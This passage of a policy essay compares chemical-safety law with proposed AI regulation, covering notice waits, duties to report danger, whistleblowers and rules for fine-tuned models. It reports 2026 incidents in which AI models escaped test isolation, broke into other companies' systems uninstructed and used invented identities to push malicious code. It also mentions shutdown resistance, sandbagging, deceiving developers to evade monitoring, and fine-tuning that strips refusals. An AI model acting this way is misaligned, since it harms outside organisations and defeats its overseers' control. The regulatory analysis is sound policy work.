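The rule must exempt testing, or nobody could lawfully gather the evidence for a notice. TSCA's research exemption is a precedent, but an AI version would need stricter conditions. During one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, models with reduced safeguards escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Anyone relying on the exemption should therefore have to isolate the test from the internet and monitor it.

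TSCA's 90-day wait, which EPA can double, would be long for AI. If the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by more than half in 90 days. The agent software and competing models change in that time, even though the model under review does not.

Companies have recently accepted shorter waits voluntarily. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks on 30 November 2026 to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Both waits came before release, when no customer depended on the model. They suggest that developers could tolerate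 a 30-day wait, with one extension for stated reasons. It is less certain that a regulator could reach a sound decision in that time.

The length of the wait matters less than what customers lose during it. A rule could hold the model to the conditions under which the regulator last cleared it, rather than shut it down entirely. In the example, the developer could not easily recognise the new software, because it sends requests much as other programs do. But the developer could block intrusion work for everyone except vetted customers and leave the rest of the service running. If the regulator missed its deadline, the block could stay in place, as under TSCA, and customers would lose much less than in a complete shutdown.

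Monitoring the vetted customers would add to that cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own research systems takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a good deal. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work. Half an hour is far shorter than any notice procedure, but an agent may do a lot of damage in that time.

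### Named capabilities or tested conditions

EPA can name the uses that worry it or treat every departure from accepted conditions as a new use, and an AI regulator would have the same choice. With a list of named capabilities, developers would know what to test for and when to file. But the list would omit any capability its drafters did not think of or decided to handle elsewhere. Anthropic's policy, for example, has no hacking threshold.

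OpenAI partly guards against such gaps with a watch list. Besides its three main fields, it studies capabilities that it cannot yet measure well enough or that are dangerous mainly in combination with others. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to underperform deliberately in tests. A regulator could keep a similar list and require developers to report what they find, without making anyone wait, but the list would still leave out dangers that nobody had thought of.

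The alternative is to require notice for any use outside the tested conditions, which would include the model's version and safeguards, its tools and agent software, the amount of computation it may use, and perhaps the kind of user. The new software in the example would require notice immediately, whatever skill it brought out. So would a hospital linking the model to its appointment calendar, or a novelist letting it work on a plot for longer than any tester had.

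The boundary is hard to draw because, as Wang and colleagues note, a general-purpose model has no single task to test. EPA can rely on departures from an order because an order for a marine adhesive, for example, describes a handful of activities, and most companies that handle the resin never want to do anything else.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on applications and their effects, because rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Their argument is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on the setting, but less so for hacking, where the person using the model on a hospital's network may be a criminal who will not file anything. In that case, the developer is the only party on whom a regulator can usefully impose a duty.

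A combination would work better than either style. OpenAI reviews a changed deployment only if it might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. A law could make this more definite by listing the departures that oblige a developer to test again for the named capabilities:

- it releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model
- it removes a safeguard for a whole class of customers
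- it lets the model run for, say, ten times longer than in the tests
- widely used agent software, whoever wrote it, clearly outperforms the software used in the tests

The developer would file a notice only if the new result reached the trigger, so the hospital and the novelist would file nothing. The fourth entry covers the invented example, which OpenAI's list of changes would probably miss. Periodic retesting would still be necessary, because better prompts can bring out new capabilities and no list of departures would include those prompts. A separate duty to report evidence would have to cover any severe danger that matches no named capability.

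### Stale tests, too many notices and harmless uses

Tests for AI capabilities go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or be stricter than the danger warrants. It revised at least one of its thresholds in April, May and July 2026. EPA's rule on thermomycolin took effect almost 20 months after the order it was based on. An AI rule that took that long could require developers to run a test that every new model passes.

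The usual reply is to put the capability in the rule and the test in guidance that officials can change quickly. OpenAI did something like this when it replaced ExploitBench with newer problems while keeping its definition of Critical. But a vaguely defined capability and a changeable test leave companies unsure of their duties. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. This is tolerable in a voluntary policy, but a company facing a penalty is entitled to know the standard beforehand. The NSA's classified benchmark has the same weakness. A regulator could publish the type of test, the number of runs and the pass mark, and keep only the networks used in the test secret so that developers cannot train on them.

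The risk of too many notices depends almost entirely on who must file. If a model had a million business customers and one in a thousand used it outside the tested conditions each year, the regulator would receive a thousand notices a year from them, ten times as many as EPA received for new uses of chemicals in the whole period from June 2016 to April 2025. If only developers had to file, and only about capabilities, the number would fall to perhaps a few dozen. McKernon and colleagues would reduce it further by grouping models into families and asking for up-to-date information only on the most capable members. This is reasonable for hacking skill, though a weaker model with poorer safeguards could be more dangerous in practice. EPA's experience suggests that too few notices may be the more likely problem, particularly if developers can avoid filing by not looking for dangers.

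Good drafting can reduce delays to harmless work but not eliminate them. When OpenAI limited Astra's cyber abilities, it acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if a business reaches the model through its own software, the task stops.

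Vetted access helps defenders only if they can get it. A bank with a security department will find it easier to prove its good faith than a contractor who maintains computers for three small clinics, although the clinics may be just as exposed to attack. A rule that limits a capability to vetted users should therefore require the developer to answer access requests within a few days and explain any refusal.

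## The duty to report new evidence of danger

A rule triggered by evidence about a model works only if the evidence reaches the regulator, and the developer usually has it first. Chemical companies also usually get the evidence first, because they run or pay for most of the tests on their own products. Three laws require them to report new evidence of danger: section 8(e) of TSCA for American industrial chemicals, section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA for American pesticides, and Article 22 of REACH for chemicals in the European Union.

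| | TSCA section 8(e) | FIFRA section 6(a)(2) | REACH Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes the chemical | Holders of a registration and, with some exceptions, former holders for five years | Every company that has registered the substance |
| What triggers a report | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk | New facts about harmful effects, including allegations about single incidents | New knowledge of risks that changes the safety report or safety data sheet |
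| Deadline | 30 days | 15 days for an alleged human death, 30 days for studies, up to five months for minor incidents | Six months, or longer if the company must run tests or revise its safety report |
| What the authority does | EPA screens each notice and may look further | EPA logs and screens each report and may change the registration | The European Chemicals Agency checks that the updated file is complete and may examine it later |

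### How much evidence is enough

Under Section 8(e), companies must report evidence that falls far short of proof. Suppose a laboratory finds a significant increase in tumours among rats exposed to a solvent. The manufacturer must report the finding even if it has older studies that found no increase and believes that nobody inhales the solvent, according to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company weighs how serious an effect is against how likely it is to occur, and the more serious the effect, the less exposure matters. For cancer and birth defects, the toxic result alone is enough to require a report. The company cannot use reassuring studies to discount the result, and the solvent's economic benefits are irrelevant.

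The duty also covers chemicals still in research. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to report that an unreleased model had broken into a defended test network.

Under the pesticide rules in eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, a company must report a toxic effect in a new study if, compared with everything it has already submitted, the effect appears in a different organ, at a lower dose, more often, or in another species. This may be the best trigger to copy for AI, because it needs no agreed definition of "dangerous". A developer would report when a model attacked a new kind of target, succeeded more often than in any earlier submission, or succeeded with less computation, which is roughly equivalent to a lower dose.

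Two other pesticide provisions close loopholes. A company that stops a reportable study early must tell EPA and explain why, so it can't quietly abandon a test that is going badly. It must also report any other information that it "knows, or reasonably should know" might give EPA a reason to reconsider the product's registration.

FIFRA's reporting duty covers "unreasonable" adverse effects, and industry groups once argued that companies could decide which effects were unreasonable. A federal court rejected this argument in 1980, according to EPA's *Submission of Unreasonable Adverse Effects Information under FIFRA Section 6(a)(2)* (2018). Companies must report the facts, and EPA decides whether the effects are unreasonable. An AI law that required reports only of "unacceptable" capabilities would invite the same dispute.

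REACH gives companies more time to act but requires them to be more alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) counts information as new if the company has learned of it since its last update, or could reasonably have been expected to, "whether or not the information actually existed before then". That wording would have avoided the argument over "new" in the Inhance case. The regulation also requires companies to monitor relevant information continuously. If new knowledge calls for further standard tests, the company must begin negotiating a contract with a laboratory within three months of recognising that need, and update its file within three months of the final results.

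Six months is the maximum, and companies are supposed to act sooner. But it would be far too long for an AI model. The Commission set these deadlines because it had found that companies were not complying well with the original duty, which only required them to act "without undue delay".

### What reaches the authorities, and what they do with it

EPA received 25,222 initial notices under section 8(e) between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. Recently it has averaged 552 a year, from only about 35 companies. Large and medium-sized firms file nearly all of the notices, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce reportable evidence.

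EPA estimates that a company spends about 50 hours on each notice. The agency's own budget for the scheme works out to about seven hours per notice, including record-keeping and answering questions. Staff screen each notice to decide whether it deserves more attention, but they don't assess the risk or consult other data on the chemical at that stage. Section 8(e) sets no deadline for EPA to act on a notice. Section 4(f) of TSCA does set one, but only for information that indicates a significant risk of serious or widespread harm to people. EPA then has 180 days, extendable by up to 90, to start action against the risk or publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable. Companies sometimes act without waiting for EPA, and many have told the agency that they changed a label, altered a process or stopped production because of the findings they reported.

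Pesticide reports are much more numerous. *Annual Reporting and Recordkeeping per IC in the Cosolidated ICR*, a table from EPA, estimates 107,798 incident submissions a year and only 237 submissions of studies. The expected total at the previous renewal was 93,000, according to the National Law Review. Companies can report minor incidents as simple counts, which is sensible at almost 300 submissions a day. EPA does not guarantee that its incident database is complete, and warns that careful analysis would reveal errors.

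Even rough counts of reports can reveal a pattern that a single report might not show. In 2009 EPA noticed a rise in reports of pets harmed by flea and tick treatments applied to the skin, with injuries ranging from irritation to death. A team of veterinarians analysed the reports, and EPA announced its findings by March 2010. It then asked for standardised reports and label changes.

The worst failures under section 8(e) happened after the notices arrived. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent EPA 16 reports on GenX, its replacement for PFOA, describing cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) notes that EPA published toxicity assessments in October 2021, more than 15 years after the first report, and based them largely on DuPont's studies. By then, GenX had entered the drinking water of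 more than a million people in North Carolina. The information was in a public database, but EPA does not seem to have noticed it.

EPA then almost stopped publishing the notices. It had posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but from January 2019 to the autumn of 2021 it received at least 1,240 and posted one. Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the notices were going "into a black hole" and that assessors could hardly find them. EPA disputed this, saying that staff reviewed every notice and used the data routinely. EPA (2022) said the gap in publication arose because the one employee who did the work, largely by hand, had retired in December 2018. It said colleagues who might have taken over were busy making the review of new chemicals more transparent.

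EPA resumed posting reports on 25 January 2022, weeks after the environmental group PEER sued for the records. PEER put the backlog at more than 1,300 reports. A government office receiving notices about AI models could fall behind in the same way, and much sooner, if it has few staff and no deadline for handling each notice.

### DuPont's twenty-year delay

In 1981 DuPont obtained blood data from pregnant workers and their babies. The data were the first direct evidence in humans that PFOA crosses the placenta. DuPont did not report the data to EPA. It also learned in the 1980s that tap water in homes near its West Virginia plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed, and did not report that either. EPA found out in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont on behalf of local residents.

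In its memorandum on the settlement, EPA calculated that the maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million, counting every day from June 1981 to March 2001. The agency doubted that it could collect the full amount, and DuPont had arguments for two reductions. If a judge had decided that withholding the data did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency would have divided the sum by 30 under its penalty policy, leaving $6.1 million. If a judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million.

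DuPont settled in December 2005 for a penalty of $10.25 million and another $6.25 million for scientific and educational programmes. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10-Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA* describes this as the largest civil penalty EPA had collected. It covered eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). Even if the whole penalty had been for the 1981 data, it would have come to about $1,400 for each day the company failed to report them, a weak deterrent for a company of that size.

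But in May 2006, five months after the settlement was announced, DuPont told EPA that it had failed to submit 176 other studies on rats. EPA decided that 57 of them should have been reported, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the penalty led DuPont to search its files.

### What AI laws require developers to report

The main AI laws base their reporting duties on incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident counts as serious only if it has already led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

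California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
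- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Under the law, an event is "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is hurt, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions.

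| Law | Deadline | Must a developer report a newly discovered capability before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Not as a serious incident |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Often, by updating its report on the model |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, unless the model deceives its developer as described above |
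| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No, with the same exception |

The Code of Practice comes closest to the chemical duties. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds, for example because better elicitation has brought out new abilities. This duty resembles Article 22 of REACH and is similarly vague about timing, requiring only that the developer finish the update within a reasonable period. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

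SB 53 has a weaker counterpart, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A summary might well mention a new capability, but the duty does not cover models that customers use, and a developer that discovers a capability the day after sending one summary could wait three months to report it.

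The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader rule. It would have treated a model's acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test is close to TSCA's because it depends on what an event reveals about the danger. Amendments replaced it with California's narrower list, and events within months showed the drawback of that change.

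### The 2026 intrusions

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found that three of its models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests in which staff had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic announced this on 30 July and later disclosed a fourth case. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company. By the end of September the list of companies with such incidents also included Google, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). *The Indian Express* had reported that month that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

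Government testers had a similar accident. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It found that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. AISI believes no real harm resulted. It had published a report by 5 August, within eight days of noticing the unusual data.

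AI laws probably did not require anyone to report these events. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack because nobody died or was injured, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. The law's clause on deception would not have helped much either, because it covers models that deceive their own developer, and the agent with the invented identities deceived a stranger.

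It is less clear whether European rules required a report. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, so a company that had signed it would have been wise to report. But the Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes one of the listed harms. Xinhua found no sign of large-scale data theft or lasting damage in the public disclosures, so a company could argue that the break-ins were not "serious". The European Commission also could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their first disclosures. New York's law was not yet in force.

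TSCA's test would have been easier to apply. An uninstructed break-in at a real company reasonably supports the conclusion that a model presents a substantial risk, even if the break-in did little damage. By the same reasoning, the developer would have had to report that the model could carry out such an attack as soon as it had reliable test results showing this. The intrusions would then have been new evidence of a danger the developer had already reported to the regulator.

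The companies therefore chose largely for themselves when to speak and how much to say. Some outsiders suspected their motives. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's cyber skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Announcing that a model is a formidable hacker may impress some customers, an incentive that chemical manufacturers lack when they learn that a solvent causes tumours. A reporting rule should therefore require test records and logs rather than a description, since an AI company may have reasons to exaggerate a skill as well as to hide one.

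Disclosure also had a drawback for OpenAI. On 16 November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the attack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards. The suit may be justified, since the victim was a real company, but other developers will have noticed that OpenAI published an account in July and faced a lawsuit in November. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company had asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had once opposed.

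### The incentive not to look

If a company must report only the evidence of danger it already has, it has a reason not to look for more. EPA says that section 8(e) does not require anyone to search for information, and that pesticide companies have "no obligation to create or seek out adverse effects information" under section 6(a)(2). This problem is worse for industrial chemicals, because other parts of pesticide law do require tests.

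An invented example shows how strong the incentive not to test can be. A developer can run a thorough hacking test on a released model for $12,000. The test has a 10% chance of revealing a reportable capability, and the resulting restrictions would cost $5 million in lost business. The expected cost of testing is therefore $512,000. If the developer does not test, outsiders have a 40% chance of finding any such capability, which would lead to the same restrictions, so the expected cost of not testing is $200,000.

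To make testing worthwhile, the law would have to fine developers that had not tested for a capability when outsiders found it first. Outsiders would do so in 4% of cases, so the fine would need to be about $7.8 million. If outsiders found 80% of such capabilities instead of 40%, a fine of $1.4 million would be enough. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and SB 53 would not treat an undiscovered capability as a violation.

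The example leaves out reasons developers have to test. They want to know what they are selling, and a hacking skill can attract paying customers. Many also want to prevent harm. The incentive not to look is probably weaker for skills a company can sell than for embarrassing discoveries, such as safeguards that fail or an agent that reads private messages without asking. A regulator can rely least on goodwill for those discoveries.

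### Making it safer to look and to tell

Required testing is the most direct remedy, because a developer that must run a test cannot stay ignorant of its result. Any such rule should borrow the pesticide provision on abandoned studies, so that a developer cannot stop a series of runs after the first worrying success and call the test incomplete. The "reasonably should know" standard in the pesticide rules and its equivalent in REACH would help with discoveries outside the required tests. For example, a developer could not claim ignorance of a technique for bypassing its model's safeguards if the technique had been circulating publicly for a month.

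EPA has tried leniency for late reports on a large scale. By 1991 companies were complaining that its penalties discouraged them from auditing their own files, since every old study they found would expose them to a fine. EPA made a one-time offer under which a company that searched its files and handed over overdue studies would pay $15,000 for each one involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. At $6,000 a study, a company reached the limit with its 167th and paid nothing for the rest. By 1996, 123 companies had settled, and EPA had received thousands of overdue studies.

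The terms also gave companies good reason to hand over old studies they were unsure about. If a company decided that a study was not reportable and EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied to that study. The number of studies submitted shows how badly the duty had worked until then. For more than a decade, companies had kept results in their files that the law required them to report within weeks.

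However, EPA kept amending the programme for five years, and DuPont later used the confusion in its defence, arguing that EPA had waived penalties for unreported contamination, including that of tap water near its plant. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and EPA agreed to limit the penalty on that count. An AI amnesty should be short and state clearly which violations it covers.

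A regulator offering such an amnesty could ask developers to search the logs of past tests for intrusions and other unauthorised actions. Anthropic found its own cases soon after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that old logs contain incidents nobody has looked for. The amnesty should cover only late reporting, so a company whose model damaged someone's systems would still owe compensation. Offering a second amnesty would encourage developers to delay reporting in the expectation of another.

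Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows of a danger and keeps quiet. DuPont had the placental data for almost 20 years, and EPA got them only because of a lawsuit about something else. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who finds an alarming result while fixing a billing system probably doesn't qualify, and neither does an outside contractor who tests models.

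California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but it protects them mainly when they report a breach of the law, so it does little for employees who report a dangerous capability that their company can legally hide. A duty to report capabilities would make hiding one a violation, which any employee could then safely disclose. Regulatory agencies also need whistleblowers on their own staff. The public learned of EPA's unpublished notices partly from anonymous staff who feared retribution.

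Outside researchers already find much of what AI developers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Under chemical law, EPA accepts voluntary notices from universities, unions, citizens and anyone else without a duty to report, but it receives only about five a year. California's SB 53 requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but this doesn't cover a capability that a researcher finds before it causes harm.

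A better arrangement would copy the rule for pesticide complaints. When someone tells a pesticide company that a product has hurt a person or animal, the company must pass the allegation to EPA even if it doubts the story, unless it has facts that clearly disprove it. A similar rule could require AI developers to forward any credible outside report of a dangerous capability within a few days, with their own comments attached. Researchers would also need a promise that developers will not close their accounts or sue them for good-faith testing. Without it, the people most likely to find a dangerous capability would risk losing access to the model by reporting it.

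## Downstream users and fine-tuned models

A developer can report only what it knows, and it may know little about a version of its model that a customer has altered. Chemical manufacturers, likewise, may know little about what their business customers do with a substance. REACH deals with this by giving duties to "downstream users", but not to consumers. Downstream users are businesses, such as paint factories and furniture workshops, that use a substance in their work but did not make or import it.

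### How the conditions for safe use travel

Under REACH, a company that registers at least ten tonnes a year of a hazardous substance must assess how people can use it safely. The company lists the uses it has assessed, known as identified uses, and writes exposure scenarios for them. These describe the conditions that make a use safe, such as how much ventilation a room needs and which gloves workers should wear. The company attaches the scenarios to the safety data sheet it gives its customers, who pass the information on to their own customers.

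Suppose a furniture workshop buys a solvent whose scenario covers brushing it on in a ventilated room, but the workshop wants to spray it. According to reachonline.eu's *Article 37*, which reproduces that part of REACH, the workshop can do one of the following:

- ask its supplier in writing to cover spraying, with enough detail for an assessment, which the supplier must deal with before its next delivery or within a month, whichever is later
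- change its practice to fit the scenario, in this case by going back to brushing
- assess spraying itself in a chemical safety report, and notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)

If a workshop wants to spray a solvent but its supplier cannot cover that use for health or environmental reasons, the supplier must explain why in writing to the workshop and the European Chemicals Agency. The workshop can still spray the solvent if its own assessment shows how to control the risks.

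The workshop must complete that assessment within twelve months of receiving a data sheet with the substance's registration number. REACHReady (2019), a British compliance service, advises users to notify ECHA before they start or resume the use, and in any case within six months of receiving the number. *Downstream Users*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, adds that the user does not have to send ECHA the assessment. This is a much weaker check than an American new-use rule. Nobody has to approve the spraying, and officials may never read the assessment. A workshop already spraying when the data sheet arrives can also continue for up to a year before finishing the assessment.

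Article 37 also exempts several kinds of user from writing a report, mainly businesses that use less than a tonne of the substance a year, buy it in a sufficiently dilute mixture, or use it for product research with the risks under control. Users below one tonne must still consider and control the risks and notify ECHA.

### Few reports and uneven compliance

ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts 1,132 notifications from 422 businesses between May 2011 and December 2018, or about 150 a year. In 968 of them, the user was preparing its own safety report, and in 158 it relied on the one-tonne exemption.

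Users could give more than one reason for preparing a report. By far the most common, with 1,076 mentions, was that the supplier had not covered the use even though the user had asked. Only 32 mentions were of a supplier advising against the use. Suppliers therefore seem to have left requests unanswered, or declined them for commercial reasons, more often than they objected on safety grounds. Users whose suppliers agreed had no reason to notify ECHA, so these figures don't measure how often suppliers agree to such requests.

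Inspections suggest that many users who should have notified ECHA did not. In 2017, inspectors from 29 countries visited 898 companies, 519 of them as users of chemicals, according to ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018). About a quarter of the users had not received a data sheet with exposure scenarios for the hazardous substance they used. In 3% of the cases checked, or roughly eleven companies, the supplier had not identified the company's use. In another 2%, the right scenario was missing. None of these companies had written its own safety report.

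Eleven companies are too few for a precise estimate, and inspectors did not choose them at random. But even a 3% rate would be hard to reconcile with the number of notifications. If, say, 100,000 European businesses were using such substances, about 3,000 would have had an uncovered use, seven times as many as ever notified ECHA.

The information that does reach users can be hard to apply. More than three quarters of the suppliers sent every customer the same set of scenarios. About a third of the sets contained more than ten scenarios, a few contained more than fifty, and many had no table of contents. The workshop would have to search the set for its own use. In 63% of the safety reports that inspectors compared, the supplier had copied the scenarios word for word. ECHA also found serious defects in the reports themselves, including missing scenarios and vague precautions, and copying can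 pass these defects on to every user further down the supply chain.

Of the 665 measures inspectors took, 69% were verbal or written advice and 4% were fines. Inspectors checked more than 2,500 data sheets in 2023. Suppliers had provided the sheets in 96% of the cases where they were required, but 18% of the sheets lacked a required exposure scenario, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the agency's announcement. Users also neglect a separate duty to notify ECHA when they use certain substances of very high concern. CIRS Group's *ECHA publishes 2024 annual work report* gives 766 notifications for 2024, when ECHA had expected 3,000.

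The duty works best when it is easy to follow. Sending a document to a customer is easy, but a small business may have no one who can check fifty scenarios or write a toxicological assessment. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because a company can pay for it without employing anyone who knows how to test a model for dangerous skills.

### The one-third rule for altered models

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who alters another company's model also becomes a provider, but only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the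 alteration used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A hypothetical example shows how high that threshold is. Training most large language models takes about 6 × P × D arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a business then fine-tunes it on 50,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each. The costs below assume that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

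| | Tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $75 million |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $25 million |
| Threshold if the business cannot learn or estimate the original figure | 1.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |
| The fine-tune | 100 million | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | $500 |

The business would have to do 50,000 times as much training to become a provider. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the business would, in effect, become a provider if it trained the model on a third as much data as its developer did.

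The third row applies a substitute threshold for businesses that cannot find out how much computation went into the original model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and if the original model has such risk, the substitute threshold is a third of that number. For the invented model, this is stricter than the ordinary threshold, but the fine-tune is still almost 14,000 times too small to reach it.

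The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models alike, because the same fine-tune takes more computation on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). That aim is reasonable, since a bakery that fine-tunes a model to answer customers in its own style should not have to produce the same paperwork as an AI laboratory.

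A business that crosses the threshold must document only its own alteration and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered one does too. The business must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer cannot escape its duties by calling an update a new product.

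### Why computation is a poor measure of danger

The fine-tuning experiments described earlier are a serious problem for the one-third rule, because they show that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less computation than the rule's threshold. Betley and colleagues produced broadly malicious behaviour with about 6,000 examples. If each example had been 500 tokens long, the same training on the hypothetical model would have used less than a millionth of the threshold. The capability-enhancing fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would typically fall far below it too.

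A business that trains a model on trillions of extra tokens has very probably changed it a good deal, as the Commission's reasoning implies, but a business that uses only a few million may have changed it a good deal too. Teaching a model a new language takes a lot of data because the model has to learn something it did not know. Removing its refusals takes far less because it already has the underlying skills. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that regulators like to use computation because they can define and measure it easily, but that it is often a poor proxy for the harms that follow from particular uses.

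The rules for counting computation add another weakness. In distillation, a model learns by imitating a stronger one, and the Commission does not count the computation used to train the stronger model. It generally does count the computation used to produce private training examples for a model with systemic risk, but that may be a small part of the total. A modifier can therefore transfer skills without counting the large amount of computation someone else used to develop them.

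A defender of the rule could say that computation is only an indicator of significant change. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls the threshold a rule of thumb and treats significant change as the real test. On that reading, the Commission could still pursue someone who spent $500 adding a dangerous skill. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. A business that relied on that answer could complain, much as Inhance did, that nothing had warned it the rule applied.

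### Who answers below the threshold

The guidelines move responsibility to whoever makes a large modification because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is a fair demand for obvious changes, such as the hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss before release. But no developer can test every combination of data, tools and purposes, and a modifier may use a training method that did not exist at release.

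Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that responsibility should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Someone who releases weights gives up control over what others do with them, so part of the responsibility moves to the people who alter and deploy the model. But the developer chose to give up control and could have foreseen the consequences, which weakens this argument. The Act partly accounts for this by excluding models with systemic risk from its open-source exemptions.

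A sensible division would make the developer responsible for dangers that a competent person could readily bring out with the methods known at release. The modifier would be responsible for skills it deliberately adds, safeguards it removes, and uses outside the conditions the developer tested. Both should be responsible if a developer publishes weights without trying any hostile fine-tuning and a customer then trains the model to attack networks.

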